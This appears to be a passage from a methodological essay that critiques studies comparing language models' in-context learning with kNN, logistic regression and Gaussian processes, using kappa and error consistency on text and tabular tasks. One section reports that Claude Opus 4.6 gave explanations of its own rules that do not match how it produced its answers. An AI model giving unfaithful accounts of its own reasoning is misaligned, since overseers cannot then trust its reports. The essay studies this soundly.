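The strength of the evidence depends on a comparison. How likely was this kappa if the two predictors use the same mechanism, and how likely was it if they don't? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

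odds after = odds before × P(κ | same mechanism) / P(κ | different mechanisms).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the odds stay where they were, however high kappa is.

Suppose a language model and a nearest-neighbour classifier sort news stories into four equally common topics, and their label kappa is about 0.8. On ordinary stories both are right 92% of the time. At that accuracy, unrelated errors would give about the same kappa, so the result is unsurprising whether or not they share a mechanism. Now suppose instead that the researcher had picked discriminating inputs, here stories whose nearest neighbours mostly have the wrong label. A model that recognises topics from its training should often disagree with the classifier on these, so a kappa of 0.8 would be very surprising unless the model also relies on the neighbours. With invented likelihoods, the two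 cases look like this:

| | Ordinary stories | Discriminating inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a kappa near 0.8, same mechanism | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a kappa near 0.8, different mechanisms | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.1 | 25 |
| Probability of same mechanism, starting from 50% | 53% | 96% |
| Probability of same mechanism, starting from 10% | 11% | 74% |

On the ordinary stories, a kappa at the border between "substantial" and "almost perfect" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale raises a researcher's confidence that the two predictors share a strategy from 50% to 53%. The same kappa on the discriminating inputs would make that researcher nearly certain.

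"Different mechanisms" also covers many possibilities, and its likelihood is an average over them, weighted by how plausible each one is. A researcher who considers only an implausible alternative will overrate the evidence. The usual significance test for kappa has this problem, because the only alternative it considers is that the predictors' errors are unrelated. The kappa of 0.711 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 on 1,280 images easily rules that out. But two networks that both rely on texture and process it in different ways might well fail on the same cue-conflict images too. The 0.711 is therefore strong evidence that the two networks have something in common, perhaps the cue they use, but much weaker evidence that they share an algorithm.

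Researchers can get real likelihoods only from pairs of predictors whose mechanisms they already know. In the 2020 experiments, the kappa of 0.331 between people gives a rough idea of what to expect from observers who presumably recognise objects in much the same way. Geirhos and colleagues would also have needed kappas between networks of similar accuracy that they knew to work differently. Without those, nobody can say how surprising the kappa of 0.711 was.

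## Do language models label text the way a nearest-neighbour classifier does?

Researchers who compare a language model with kNN know exactly how kNN works. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that GPT-4o-mini usually gave the same label as kNN on news topics, but that agreement beyond chance was much lower on four other tasks. They also concluded that language models behave more like kNN than like logistic regression, although their figures give little support for this.

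### The experiment

The language models were GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-7B-Chat, all small models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Narnoli and Surdeanu gave every predictor the same 1, 10, 20 or 30 retrieved demonstrations. The prompt for GPT-4o-mini listed these demonstrations, followed by an instruction to classify the new text "according to the above provided examples" and to answer with one of the permitted labels. But because labels such as "Sports" and "Business" are ordinary words, the model could have answered without any demonstrations.

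The test sets contained between 872 and 1,655 texts. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini and kNN with ten demonstrations:

| Dataset | Task | Number of labels | kNN accuracy | GPT-4o-mini accuracy | Same label | Label kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | News topic | 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 91% | 0.87 |
| News Category | News section | 10 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 84% | 0.67 |
| SST-2 | Positive or negative film review | 2 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 72% | 0.44 |
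| Implicit Prompts | Offensive or not | 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 93% | 0.33 |
| SemEval-2019 | Attitude of a social media post | 4 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 49% | 0.30 |
| AuTexTification | Human or machine author | 2 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 56% | 0.09 |

The "same label" column combines two percentages that Narnoli and Surdeanu report separately, one for texts whose ten demonstrations all have the same label and one for the rest.

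GPT-4o-mini and kNN match most often on Implicit Prompts, a collection of texts that can be offensive without using openly offensive words, but their kappa there is only 0.33. Most of the texts count as offensive and both predictors nearly always answer "offensive", so they would match on about 89% of the texts by chance.

The kappa of 0.67 for News Category is harder to explain. If two predictors match on 84% of stories and use ten labels about equally often, their kappa should be about 0.82. A kappa of 0.67 would require an expected agreement of about 0.5, which is only possible if one or two labels account for most of the answers. Either the labels are that unbalanced or one of the published figures is wrong.

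The kappa of 0.67 comes from the full test set of 1,000 stories. Narnoli and Surdeanu report 0.87 on a sample of 50 stories. They report full-test-set kappas only for GPT-4o-mini with kNN. All their other kappas between a language model and a classifier come from 50 texts per dataset.

### A vote among the demonstrations

Because kNN only counts labels in this experiment, kappa measures how often the language model's output matches the majority label in its demonstrations. A program that counted the labels in the prompt and ignored the new text would agree with kNN perfectly.

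Narnoli and Surdeanu's argument about attention concerns weighted kNN, in which closer neighbours have a larger vote. They tested this version too, and added the similarity scores to the language models' prompts. But weighted kNN's accuracy was always within 0.03 of plain kNN's, and they describe the two as behaving very similarly. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a language model gives more weight to similar demonstrations or just follows the majority.

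The paper does show that the models sometimes don't just count or weight the demonstrations' labels. When all ten demonstrations have the same label, any rule that only counts or weights their labels has to return that label. The percentages in the paper imply that GPT-4o-mini gave a different answer on 3 of 494 such stories in AG News, 29 of 231 film reviews in SST-2 and 16 of 52 posts in SemEval-2019. Qwen gave a different answer on 170 of 264 such texts in Implicit Prompts. GPT-4o-mini was probably right in most of the film review cases, since it labelled 92% of all the reviews correctly and kNN only 72%.

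Narnoli and Surdeanu looked at these texts for the opposite reason. They worried that the language models might resemble kNN only because unanimous demonstrations left little room for disagreement. So they also measured agreement on texts with mixed demonstrations, and found that GPT-4o-mini matched kNN on 82% of those in AG News and 76% of those in News Category. This answers the worry, but both predictors are right on most news stories, which already explains many of the matches. With mixed demonstrations, they matched on 66% of film reviews and on 55% of AuTexTification texts, where two predictors choosing labels by coin toss would match on 50%.

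A fairer test of the weighted version would use the model's own measure of similarity. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, tried this with GPT-J, an older open model. Kernel regression is close to weighted kNN, except that every example votes, with a weight that depends on its similarity to the new input:

ŷ = Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

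Here x is the new input, xᵢ and yᵢ are a demonstration and its label, and K measures similarity. Han and colleagues took K from the model's attention heads, components that each set how much weight to give earlier parts of the text. For each head, they averaged the demonstrations' labels using that head's weights. On SST-2, the best heads reproduced up to 89.2% of GPT-J's answers.

That is much higher than the 72% match between GPT-4o-mini and kNN on the same dataset, though the models differ and Han and colleagues chose the best heads afterwards. The attention vote was also more accurate than kNN, at up to 86.4%, and this alone would raise its agreement with a model that is right on 89.6% of reviews. The weights come from inside GPT-J, so they may already reflect information the model has computed about the review. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why changing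 the order of the demonstrations can change a language model's answer, which should make no difference to kernel regression, or why language models often do well even with random labels.

Language models may also use a much coarser measure of similarity than kNN does. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced sentence labelling in three small models to a lookup by the class of each demonstration. Replacing a demonstration with another of the same class therefore hardly changed the answer.

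### Do relevant demonstrations make a model more like kNN?

Narnoli and Surdeanu explain the large differences between datasets by proposing that a language model behaves like kNN when its demonstrations are relevant. To test this, a human annotator marked each demonstration as relevant (1) or not relevant (0) to the test text, and each text's relevance score was the average over its demonstrations. The annotator did this for 50 texts per dataset, with 1, 10 and 20 demonstrations, for a total of 1,550 judgements per dataset. A second annotator checked a small part of these, and the kappa between the two annotators was about 0.7.

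One AG News story is about airlines agreeing to cut flights at Chicago's O'Hare airport. Nine of its ten demonstrations are other reports of the same agreement, and the tenth is about job cuts at American Airlines, so the relevance score is 0.9. In SemEval-2019, the demonstrations for a post by someone about to stream the video game Apex Legends were complaints about the game's servers and several near-identical jokes about a "ridiculous man". The annotator marked none of them as relevant.

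With 20 demonstrations, average relevance ranged from 0.70 on AG News to 0.15 on SemEval-2019. Across datasets, its correlation with the kappa between GPT-4o-mini and kNN was 0.795, so a linear fit on relevance accounts for 63% of the variation in kappa. The correlation was 0.56 with one demonstration and 0.73 with ten. Narnoli and Surdeanu take the increase as a sign that the model relies more on its demonstrations when it has more of them.

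Each of these correlations is computed from only six points, one per dataset, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.795 runs from about −0.05 to 0.98. The datasets also differ in many ways besides relevance. For example, kNN's accuracy correlates with the six kappas slightly more strongly than relevance does, at 0.83. Similar texts help kNN only if they tend to have the same label, so relevance and accuracy are hard to separate.

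Individual results are also evidence against the explanation. With one demonstration, the annotator gave Implicit Prompts the highest relevance of any dataset, 0.96, but kappa was 0.19. The language models rated relevance higher than the annotator did. With 20 demonstrations, GPT-4o-mini judged 96% of those for film reviews relevant, but its kappa with kNN on the sampled reviews was only 0.57. The correlation between Qwen's relevance judgements and its kappa with kNN was −0.035 with 20 demonstrations.

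Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that a language model falls back on what it learned in training when the demonstrations are poor. The results on film reviews fit this well. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 0.92 with 1, 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, so it seems to have barely needed them. kNN can use only the demonstrations, and its accuracy stayed between 0.68 and 0.73. The neighbours may have helped so little because a review of a similar film can easily express the opposite opinion.

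To check the idea, Narnoli and Surdeanu ran each model on 50 texts per dataset, once without demonstrations and once with ten poor ones. If a model ignores poor demonstrations, its two sets of answers should agree.

| Model | AG News | News Category | SST-2 | Implicit Prompts | SemEval-2019 | AuTexTification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
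| Llama | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Qwen | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

They write that the "vast majority" of these kappas show substantial to near-perfect agreement. But only 7 of the 18 are above 0.60, where "substantial" begins on the Landis and Koch scale, and four of those seven are for GPT-4o-mini. The test also has no comparison with good demonstrations. GPT-4o-mini labels AG News stories well even without demonstrations, so those answers might agree just as closely with its answers after ten excellent ones.

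SemEval-2019 is the clearest exception. Its demonstrations had the lowest relevance with 20 examples, so GPT-4o-mini should have ignored them most, but poor demonstrations changed its answers so much that kappa was only 0.13. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy also rose from 0.58 with one demonstration to 0.74 with 30. Logistic regression improved too, from 0.39 to 0.63, while kNN never got above 0.48. GPT-4o-mini evidently learned something from demonstrations that the annotator considered irrelevant, perhaps how the dataset's creators use a label like "irrelevant".

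Llama's behaviour on AuTexTification is another exception. With a single demonstration, it repeated that demonstration's label on all 50 sampled texts, for a kappa of 1 with kNN, although the annotator considered only half of those demonstrations relevant. Llama may copy the label when it can't tell whether a machine wrote the text. GPT-4o-mini, which was no better at the task, mostly gave the same answers as it did without demonstrations. The two models respond differently to the same weak evidence, so relevance alone can't predict when a language model will agree with kNN.

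Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that they have not shown that relevance is the cause. They propose an experiment that fixes the model, the dataset and the number of demonstrations, and varies only whether the demonstrations are good or bad. If relevance matters, kappa with kNN should fall when the demonstrations get worse.

### Nearest neighbours or logistic regression?

The claim that language models are closer to kNN than to logistic regression matters most for the debate about mechanism, because it is supposed to count against the theories that compare in-context learning to gradient descent. Narnoli and Surdeanu describe the kappas for kNN as "small but consistently higher". Here are GPT-4o-mini's kappas with each classifier on the 50 sampled texts, with 20 demonstrations:

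| Dataset | Kappa with kNN | Kappa with logistic regression | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.87 | 0.84 | kNN |
| News Category | 0.84 | 0.87 | Logistic regression |
| SST-2 | 0.57 | 0.53 | kNN |
| Implicit Prompts | 0.54 | 0.30 | kNN |
| SemEval-2019 | 0.34 | 0.49 | Logistic regression |
| AuTexTification | 0.02 | 0.05 | Logistic regression |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.51 | |

Each classifier is ahead on three datasets, and most of the differences amount to about one text out of 50. With four equally common labels, one extra match raises observed agreement by 0.02 and kappa by about 0.027, so kNN's lead on AG News is one story. The gaps on News Category, SST-2 and AuTexTification are also about one text each.

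The gap of 0.24 on Implicit Prompts looks much more impressive, but it could also come from a difference of one text in how often each classifier agrees with the model. Suppose GPT-4o-mini answered "not offensive" for four of the 50 texts. If kNN gave that answer for three texts, including two of the model's four, the two predictors match on 47 texts and kappa is 0.54. If logistic regression gave it for two texts, including one of the model's four, it matches the model on 46 texts and kappa is 0.30. These are the published values, though other counts may fit too. On the full set of 1,655 texts, the kappa with kNN was 0.28.

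Without Implicit Prompts, logistic regression would have the higher average, 0.56 against 0.53. The only gap in the table that clearly involves more than a text or two is on SemEval-2019, where logistic regression matched the model on about five or six more posts than kNN did and was also much more accurate than kNN.

The other models do not settle the matter:

| Model | Demonstrations | Average kappa with kNN | Average kappa with logistic regression | Datasets where kNN is higher | Datasets where logistic regression is higher |
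|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama | 10 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama | 20 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 1 | 5 |
| Qwen | 10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen | 20 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 4 | 1 |

Across the 36 comparisons, the language model's kappa is higher with kNN in 21, higher with logistic regression in 13, and tied in two. The averages are 0.52 for kNN and 0.51 for logistic regression. Qwen agrees slightly more with kNN, but the classifier that Llama agrees with more changes between 10 and 20 demonstrations. The results with one demonstration can't distinguish the two classifiers. Logistic regression cannot learn a boundary from one example, so Narnoli and Surdeanu made it copy that example's label, which is also what kNN does.

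Their second argument for kNN is that GPT-4o-mini's kappa with kNN follows relevance more closely than its kappa with logistic regression does (R² of 0.63 against 0.27 with 20 demonstrations). But this measures how kappa varies between datasets, not how high it is. If a classifier matched the model equally well on every dataset, its kappa would not correlate with relevance.

Even a clear lead for kNN would have been hard to interpret, because the two classifiers differ in more than their rule. kNN counted labels, while logistic regression learned from the TF-IDF features of only the 10 or 20 retrieved texts. These features record how often each word occurs in a text and give more weight to words that are rare in the collection. If one story mentions "shares" and another "stocks", Sentence-BERT can detect the similarity, but TF-IDF treats the two words as unrelated. A low kappa with logistic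 regression might therefore result from its poor text features and provide little evidence about gradient descent.

Xindi Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided this mismatch in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* by giving the same demonstrations to the same language models in two ways, once in the prompt and once as training data for supervised learning. Both methods therefore start from the same network and the same representation of the text.

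Narnoli and Surdeanu warn that they tried only one simple classifier based on gradient descent, and that a non-linear one, such as a small neural network, might come closer to the language models. They also plan to test more models, datasets and tasks. They do not report the kappa between kNN and logistic regression, which would help in interpreting the results. Only texts on which the two classifiers disagree can show which one a language model is closer to, and there may have been very few among the 50.

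### Errors in other text studies

Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026), in *Prompting for the Unknown*, directly compared the errors of four language models and three conventional classifiers. The task was to identify what a customer wants from a short message, such as "My card is due to expire soon". They used three datasets with 64 to 150 kinds of request, and held back some kinds, for which the correct answer was "unknown". The language models had 8 to 70 billion parameters, and their prompts included the five most similar labelled messages. The conventional classifiers learned from five examples of each kind. One of them, SimpleShot, is related to kNN, but averages the examples of each kind and picks the kind with the nearest average.

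Grote and colleagues took a majority vote of the language models and another of the classifiers, and counted how often each vote was right.

| | Known kinds of request | Unknown kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84.6% | 19.4% |
| Only the language models right | 8.3% | 22.6% |
| Only the classifiers right | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Both wrong | 5.4% | 39.4% |
| Phi coefficient | 0.50 | 0.14 |
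| Error consistency | 0.47 | 0.14 |

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether each vote was right. Error consistency, calculated from the same percentages, has almost the same value. On known requests, both votes were wrong more than five times as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated, but on unknown requests they were both wrong barely more often than that baseline.

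The classifiers answered "unknown" when their confidence fell below a threshold that Grote and colleagues had tuned on separate data. The language models were told to answer "unknown" if unsure, and wrote out their reasoning first. Grote and colleagues think these different procedures may explain the weak overlap on unknown requests. That is plausible, but the two groups also worked very differently on known requests, where the overlap was strong. Some of that strong overlap may come from ambiguous messages that are difficult for any predictor. Combining three datasets of unequal difficulty also raises the correlation, since both groups' votes will tend to be wrong more often on the hardest dataset.

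In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) compared five combinations of language model and prompt with RoBERTa, an encoder (a smaller network that learns a particular task from many labelled examples). They measured the overlap between two predictors' errors as the number of texts that both got wrong, divided by the number that at least one got wrong.

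| Texts | Overlap between language models | Overlap between language models and RoBERTa | Overlap if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and uncivil tweets | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Texts about threats | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The language models shared about twice as many of their errors with each other as with RoBERTa. RoBERTa correctly labelled 182 of the 298 tweets that all five combinations got wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera suggest that the language models draw similar boundaries between categories because they had similar training, while RoBERTa takes its boundaries more from the labelled texts. If so, the predictors may differ in what they learned from, but not necessarily in how they process a text.

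*Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) reports a similar result for product reviews. The errors of the encoder mDeBERTa overlapped with those of three language models by only about 24%, which the study treats as support for the hypothesis that the two architectures process sentiment differently. But this kind of overlap depends heavily on how many errors each predictor makes. If one makes 80 errors and the other 40, the overlap cannot exceed 50%, even if the first predictor makes all the errors the second does.

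Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compare language models with each other, which gives a reference point that Narnoli and Surdeanu's study lacks. GPT-4o-mini's kappa of 0.87 with kNN on AG News would be more striking if its kappa with Llama on the same stories were 0.80, and much less striking if it were 0.95.

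## Does the resemblance hold for tables of numbers?

A language model can often identify a news story's topic from its words, so it may match kNN on news without using the neighbours. A table of numbers with unnamed columns gives the model much less to recognise. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave such tables to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and compared its answers with those of 252 versions of standard classifiers, including kNN, logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, to find the closest match. kNN and similar classifiers matched the model on about nine points in ten when the tables had two columns, but none of the classifiers matched it well when there were more.

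### Points on a plane

The 20 two-column tasks are patterns on a plane, such as stripes, spirals and a checkerboard. Each prompt contained the coordinates and labels of 60 points, and the model had to label the 400 points of a 20-by-20 grid over the same area. Garnelo and Czarnecki ran each task ten times, with the grid points in a different order each time, and took the most common answer for each point.

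The closest match was a Gaussian process, which agreed with the model on 91.6% of the grid. This classifier is based on the assumption that nearby points are likely to have the same label. It combines the labelled points into a probability for each label, giving distant points less influence. 1-NN, which copies the label of the closest point, agreed on 91.0%. The best matches for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B were different classifiers, but also distance-based.

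These are raw percentages, but we can estimate kappa from them. Seventeen of the tasks have two labels. If both labels are equally common, expected agreement is 0.5, and 91.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of (0.916 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.83. In one of these tasks, the points with one label fill a wedge covering about three-eighths of the square, so expected agreement is 0.53 and kappa would be 0.82. On the three tasks with three or four labels, the same 91.6% would give 0.87 or 0.89. The resemblance is therefore about as strong as on news stories, where Narnoli and Surdeanu found a kappa of 0.87 between GPT-4o-mini and kNN.

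Many of the matches are on easy points, such as those in the middle of a wide stripe, where almost any classifier that has learned the pattern gives the same label. Most of the disagreements between the model and the Gaussian process were near the boundaries.

The result also doesn't tell us which distance-based rule the model resembles. The model's agreement with the Gaussian process is only 0.6 percentage points higher than its agreement with 1-NN, a difference of about 48 of the 8,000 grid points. Garnelo and Czarnecki don't report how often the two classifiers disagree with each other. If they disagreed on 640 points, or 8% of the grid, the model would have matched the Gaussian process on 344 of them and 1-NN on 296, since with two labels it must match one or the other. Yet the two classifiers work quite differently. If one stray point lies among many with the opposite label, 1-NN gives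 the stray's label to everything right next to it, while a Gaussian process may give that area the label of the surrounding points. The 91.6% agreement is good evidence that nearby points influence the model's answers, but not that the model follows either rule.

Predicting numbers instead of labels separates the two rules better. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller Qwen3 models by giving them up to 49 input-output pairs from an unknown function and asking for the output at a new input. The models' errors were usually close to those of a Gaussian process and well below those expected from 1-NN, so the models were not just copying the nearest value. But similar errors don't show that the models work like Gaussian processes, because the functions were generated from Gaussian processes. On such functions, a Gaussian process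 with the right settings is close to the best possible method, so any good learner will have similar errors.

Akata and colleagues also tried to identify the models' assumptions more precisely, by finding which kernel made the predictions most likely. A kernel is the formula that sets how quickly the similarity between outputs fades with the distance between inputs, and so how smooth the function should be. For functions of one input, the roughest kernel fitted best. But when they ran the same analysis on predictions from a Gaussian process that they knew had the smoothest kernel, the roughest one fitted best again. Rough kernels allow a wider range of values, which makes most predictions look plausible. Garnelo and Czarnecki's search counts matching labels and does not have this flaw. However, they don't report testing the search on predictions from a known classifier, so we don't know how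 reliably it would identify the right one.

Older models drew much less regular maps. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found scattered patches of the wrong label even when a straight line separated the two classes and the prompt contained 128 examples. Shuffling the examples also changed the map, which would not happen with kNN. Garnelo and Czarnecki shuffled the grid points but kept the 60 labelled points in a fixed order, so their result doesn't show whether the order of the examples affects Claude Opus 4.6's answers. Taking the most common of ten answers probably also smoothed out some irregularities that would have lowered the agreement for a single run.

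Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, gave GPT-4o-mini artificial tables with ten columns and asked it to predict a number. In one setting, renaming the columns from "X0" and "X1" to "First_Variable" and "Second_Variable" changed its average error by 82%. In another, reversing the order of the examples changed the error by 34%. Neither change affects a standard classifier, so GPT-4o-mini's predictions must depend on more than the numbers in the table.

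### The rules the model gave

In a separate experiment, Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude Opus 4.6 to explain its answers. For each of the 20 patterns, they gave it 160 labelled points and asked it to label 40 more, describe the rule it had used and write that rule as a formula. They then plotted each formula.

| Predictions match the data? | Stated rule matches the data? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
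| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

The model stated a wrong rule on 14 of the 20 tasks. The four of these with good predictions are the clearest evidence that the model's explanations don't describe how it gets its answers, because following the wrong rule would have produced wrong labels. The other ten are harder to interpret, because Garnelo and Czarnecki compared the rule and the predictions with the data but did not report how well the rule fit the predictions. A wrong rule could still accurately describe wrong predictions.

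The predictions also failed on half of the tasks, which is odd because the model is supposed to do well in two dimensions. Asking for labels, an explanation and a formula in one reply may have made the task harder.

### Has the model seen the tables before?

For wider tables, Garnelo and Czarnecki started with 17 well-known datasets and two artificial ones. Textbooks and websites have reprinted some of these datasets for decades, so a model may know the answers from its training. To test for this, they removed every row of one class from the prompt and asked the model to label only rows of that class. With the Iris data, for example, the prompt would contain two species of flower and the test rows would all belong to the third. A classifier that learns only from the examples can't give a label it hasn't seen, so it scores zero.

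All the standard classifiers scored zero, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave nearly all the correct labels for Iris and a breast cancer dataset, and many of them for datasets on wine and banknotes. Garnelo and Czarnecki concluded that Claude had memorised these four datasets, so they dropped them. They also dropped four datasets on which no classifier could beat guessing the most common label. This left 11 tables with 4 to 60 columns.

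A model could pass this test without memorising anything. The standard prompt mentioned a class 0 and a class 1 for every table. If all the visible rows of the breast cancer data have the label 0 and the new rows look very different, a model might reasonably answer 1. Standard classifiers cannot make that inference, so their zeros don't rule out this explanation.

Other tests do give evidence of memorisation in some cases. In *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both showed signs of having memorised rows of the Iris and wine data. But results vary a lot between models. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters completed 182 of 250 Iris rows correctly, while a Llama model with 8 billion completed five. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026), by Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, flagged only two of 24 established datasets as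 probably leaked. Dropping the four suspicious tables was sensible in any case, because a model that had memorised the right answers would agree more with every accurate classifier.

### Wider tables

On the wider tables, the closest of the 252 classifiers agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on only 64.8% of rows. The 30 closest all agreed with it on between 64.0% and 64.8% of rows, and they included methods as different as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and Gaussian processes that take distant points into account.

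The model's own accuracy explains why so many methods are bunched together. On the 11 tables that Garnelo and Czarnecki kept, the model was right on 64.3% of rows. A perfect classifier would agree with it on exactly those rows. The best match in the collection agrees with it barely more often, so we can learn very little about how the model works from the order of the 30 classifiers.

The two percentages may not cover exactly the same data. The 64.3% is for the 11 tables, and the 64.8% is for the main benchmark. Garnelo and Czarnecki describe that benchmark in one place as a run on all 19 tables, but they also write that their main analyses use 11. If the 64.8% includes the four memorised tables, where the model and a good classifier should both be right most of the time, agreement on the other tables would be below 64.8%.

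Perhaps the model is an ordinary classifier that guesses more often as the table gets wider. To test this, Garnelo and Czarnecki took each classifier and replaced a random share of its answers with the most common label in the training data. The share z depended on the number of columns d:

z = σ(ad + b)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They chose a and b separately for each classifier to maximize its agreement with the model. Among the 30 closest classifiers, the largest gain was 0.64 percentage points and the highest agreement was 65.2%.

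The small gain is weak evidence against the idea, because noise added to the classifier will not fall on the same rows as the model's guesses. Suppose the model follows a classifier on 60% of rows and gives the most common label on the other 40%, and that the classifier itself gives this label half the time. The original classifier then matches the model on 80% of rows, while a copy of the classifier with the same amount of noise matches the model on only 76%. The best match would therefore come from adding no noise, so the gain would be zero even though the idea was correct.

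The low overall agreement is better evidence. Let q be the share of rows to which the classifier gives the most common label. If the idea is correct, the classifier matches the model on 1 − z + zq of the rows, and a program that always gives the most common label matches it on z + (1 − z)q. These shares add up to 1 + q, so at least one of them is at least (1 + q)/2, or about 75% if q is about one half. The tuning could have reached either extreme by setting z close to 0 or 1, but the best agreement was 65.2%.

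This argument doesn't exclude other kinds of guessing. On a table with two equally common labels, a model that followed a classifier on 30% of rows and guessed at random on the rest would match the classifier on 65%. Such a model would often give different answers to the same prompt, but Garnelo and Czarnecki used only one answer to each prompt for these tables.

In a more informative experiment, Garnelo and Czarnecki rewrote the two-column patterns with up to 64 columns, each a weighted sum of the original two. The standard classifiers, including kNN, did as well as before or better, but Claude Opus 4.6 got rapidly worse. The researchers also projected the 11 benchmark tables to different widths in the same way. With about 16 columns or more, the model did no better on most of these tables than guessing the most common label. If it compared rows across all columns as accurately as kNN does,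 its performance should not have dropped.

The model could still read wide tables. When Garnelo and Czarnecki included the correct label as an extra column, it found and copied that column almost perfectly, even when the table had 60 columns. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer labels at a time made no difference.

Grushina and colleagues saw a similar decline in other models that had no labelled examples. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.608 to 0.526, where 0.5 is guessing, as a measure of the data's underlying dimensionality rose from 4.8 to 32. But a purpose-built classifier with 16 examples followed the same pattern, so the higher-dimensional datasets may simply have been harder.

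Garnelo and Czarnecki call their account "behavioural, not mechanistic" because they had no access to the model's weights or internal activity. They claim that the model predicts like a distance-based method in two dimensions and like none of their classifiers in higher dimensions, but they leave open how it makes its predictions in either case.

### Eight shared neighbours

To answer as kNN does, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the closest rows itself before using their labels. *Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested only the step after the search. For each row to be labelled, a program found the eight most similar labelled rows and gave them to both a language model and weighted kNN. The language model saw the neighbours' features and labels, listed from nearest to farthest, but not the distances.

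The tests covered two Gemma models from Google and two Qwen models on 19 datasets. The last two columns of the table are averages of the rates reported for each dataset.

| Predictor | Mean accuracy | kNN wrong, model right | kNN right, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 85.50% | | |
| Gemma3-27B | 85.26% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | 83.57% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.55% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
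| Qwen3-8B | 81.97% | 3.6% | 7.2% |

In 1,000 typical rows, Gemma3-27B corrects the vote on about 32 and spoils it on about 34.

Wang and colleagues do not report kappa, but their figures allow an estimate of error consistency on the 13 datasets with two labels, where the two rates add up to all the disagreements. Here are five examples for Gemma3-27B.

| Dataset | kNN accuracy | Gemma3-27B accuracy | Different labels | Error consistency |
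|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 74.3% | 68.3% | 23.1% | 0.44 |
| PC3 (software defects) | 89.3% | 88.5% | 8.9% | 0.55 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 91.3% | 90.1% | 6.2% | 0.63 |
| MAGIC Gamma (telescope signals) | 84.5% | 84.7% | 6.8% | 0.74 |
| QSAR (chemicals that biodegrade) | 85.3% | 85.3% | 4.9% | 0.80 |

The average kappa over all 13 is about 0.69, close to the 0.711 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 on cue-conflict images. The shared neighbours, unlike accuracy, can explain this level of agreement. If most of the eight neighbours have the wrong label, any predictor that relies on them is likely to be wrong, however it uses them.

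The results vary with how much the neighbours' labels agree. When all eight neighbours had the same label, the language models almost always returned it, as kNN must.

When the most common label had only four of the eight votes, three of the four language models were more accurate than kNN, with Gemma3-27B ahead of it by 3.6 percentage points. With two labels this is a tie, so counting votes would give no answer. Gemma3-27B must have used something else, such as the values in particular columns or prior knowledge of the subject, since the prompts included the column names and a task description. Its advantage over kNN was 8.1 points among the 20% of rows with the closest neighbours. Among the 20% with the most distant neighbours, all four language models did worse than kNN, by 1.6 to 9.8 points.

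kNN was more accurate than every language model when five, six or seven neighbours agreed. The largest gap was 9.9 points, for Qwen3-8B when five agreed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language models disrupt useful evidence from the neighbours. But some of these errors could come from a model that counts labels without weighting them by distance. If three very close neighbours have one label and five distant ones have another, a plain count and the weighted vote can give different answers. Wang and colleagues compared the models only with the weighted vote, so their results can't distinguish a model that counts labels from one that ignores the neighbours.

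They also changed the neighbours, choosing eight of the 32 nearest rows so that the labels were as evenly balanced as possible. Accuracy fell on all 19 datasets, from an average of 84.2% to 76.7% for Gemma3-12B and from 82.6% to 72.0% for Qwen3-8B. The drop suggests that the models depend heavily on which neighbours they see, though the balanced sets also contained more distant rows. The remaining accuracy suggests that the models don't only count labels, but this is less certain because some sets of 32 rows would have been too one-sided to balance.

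In another test, the program searched for neighbours with text embeddings instead of comparing the columns directly. Average accuracy fell by about 16 points for both kNN and Gemma3-12B, and by 24 points for Qwen3-8B. Much of the resemblance between the language models and kNN on these tables therefore seems to come from the search, which the program does for all of them.

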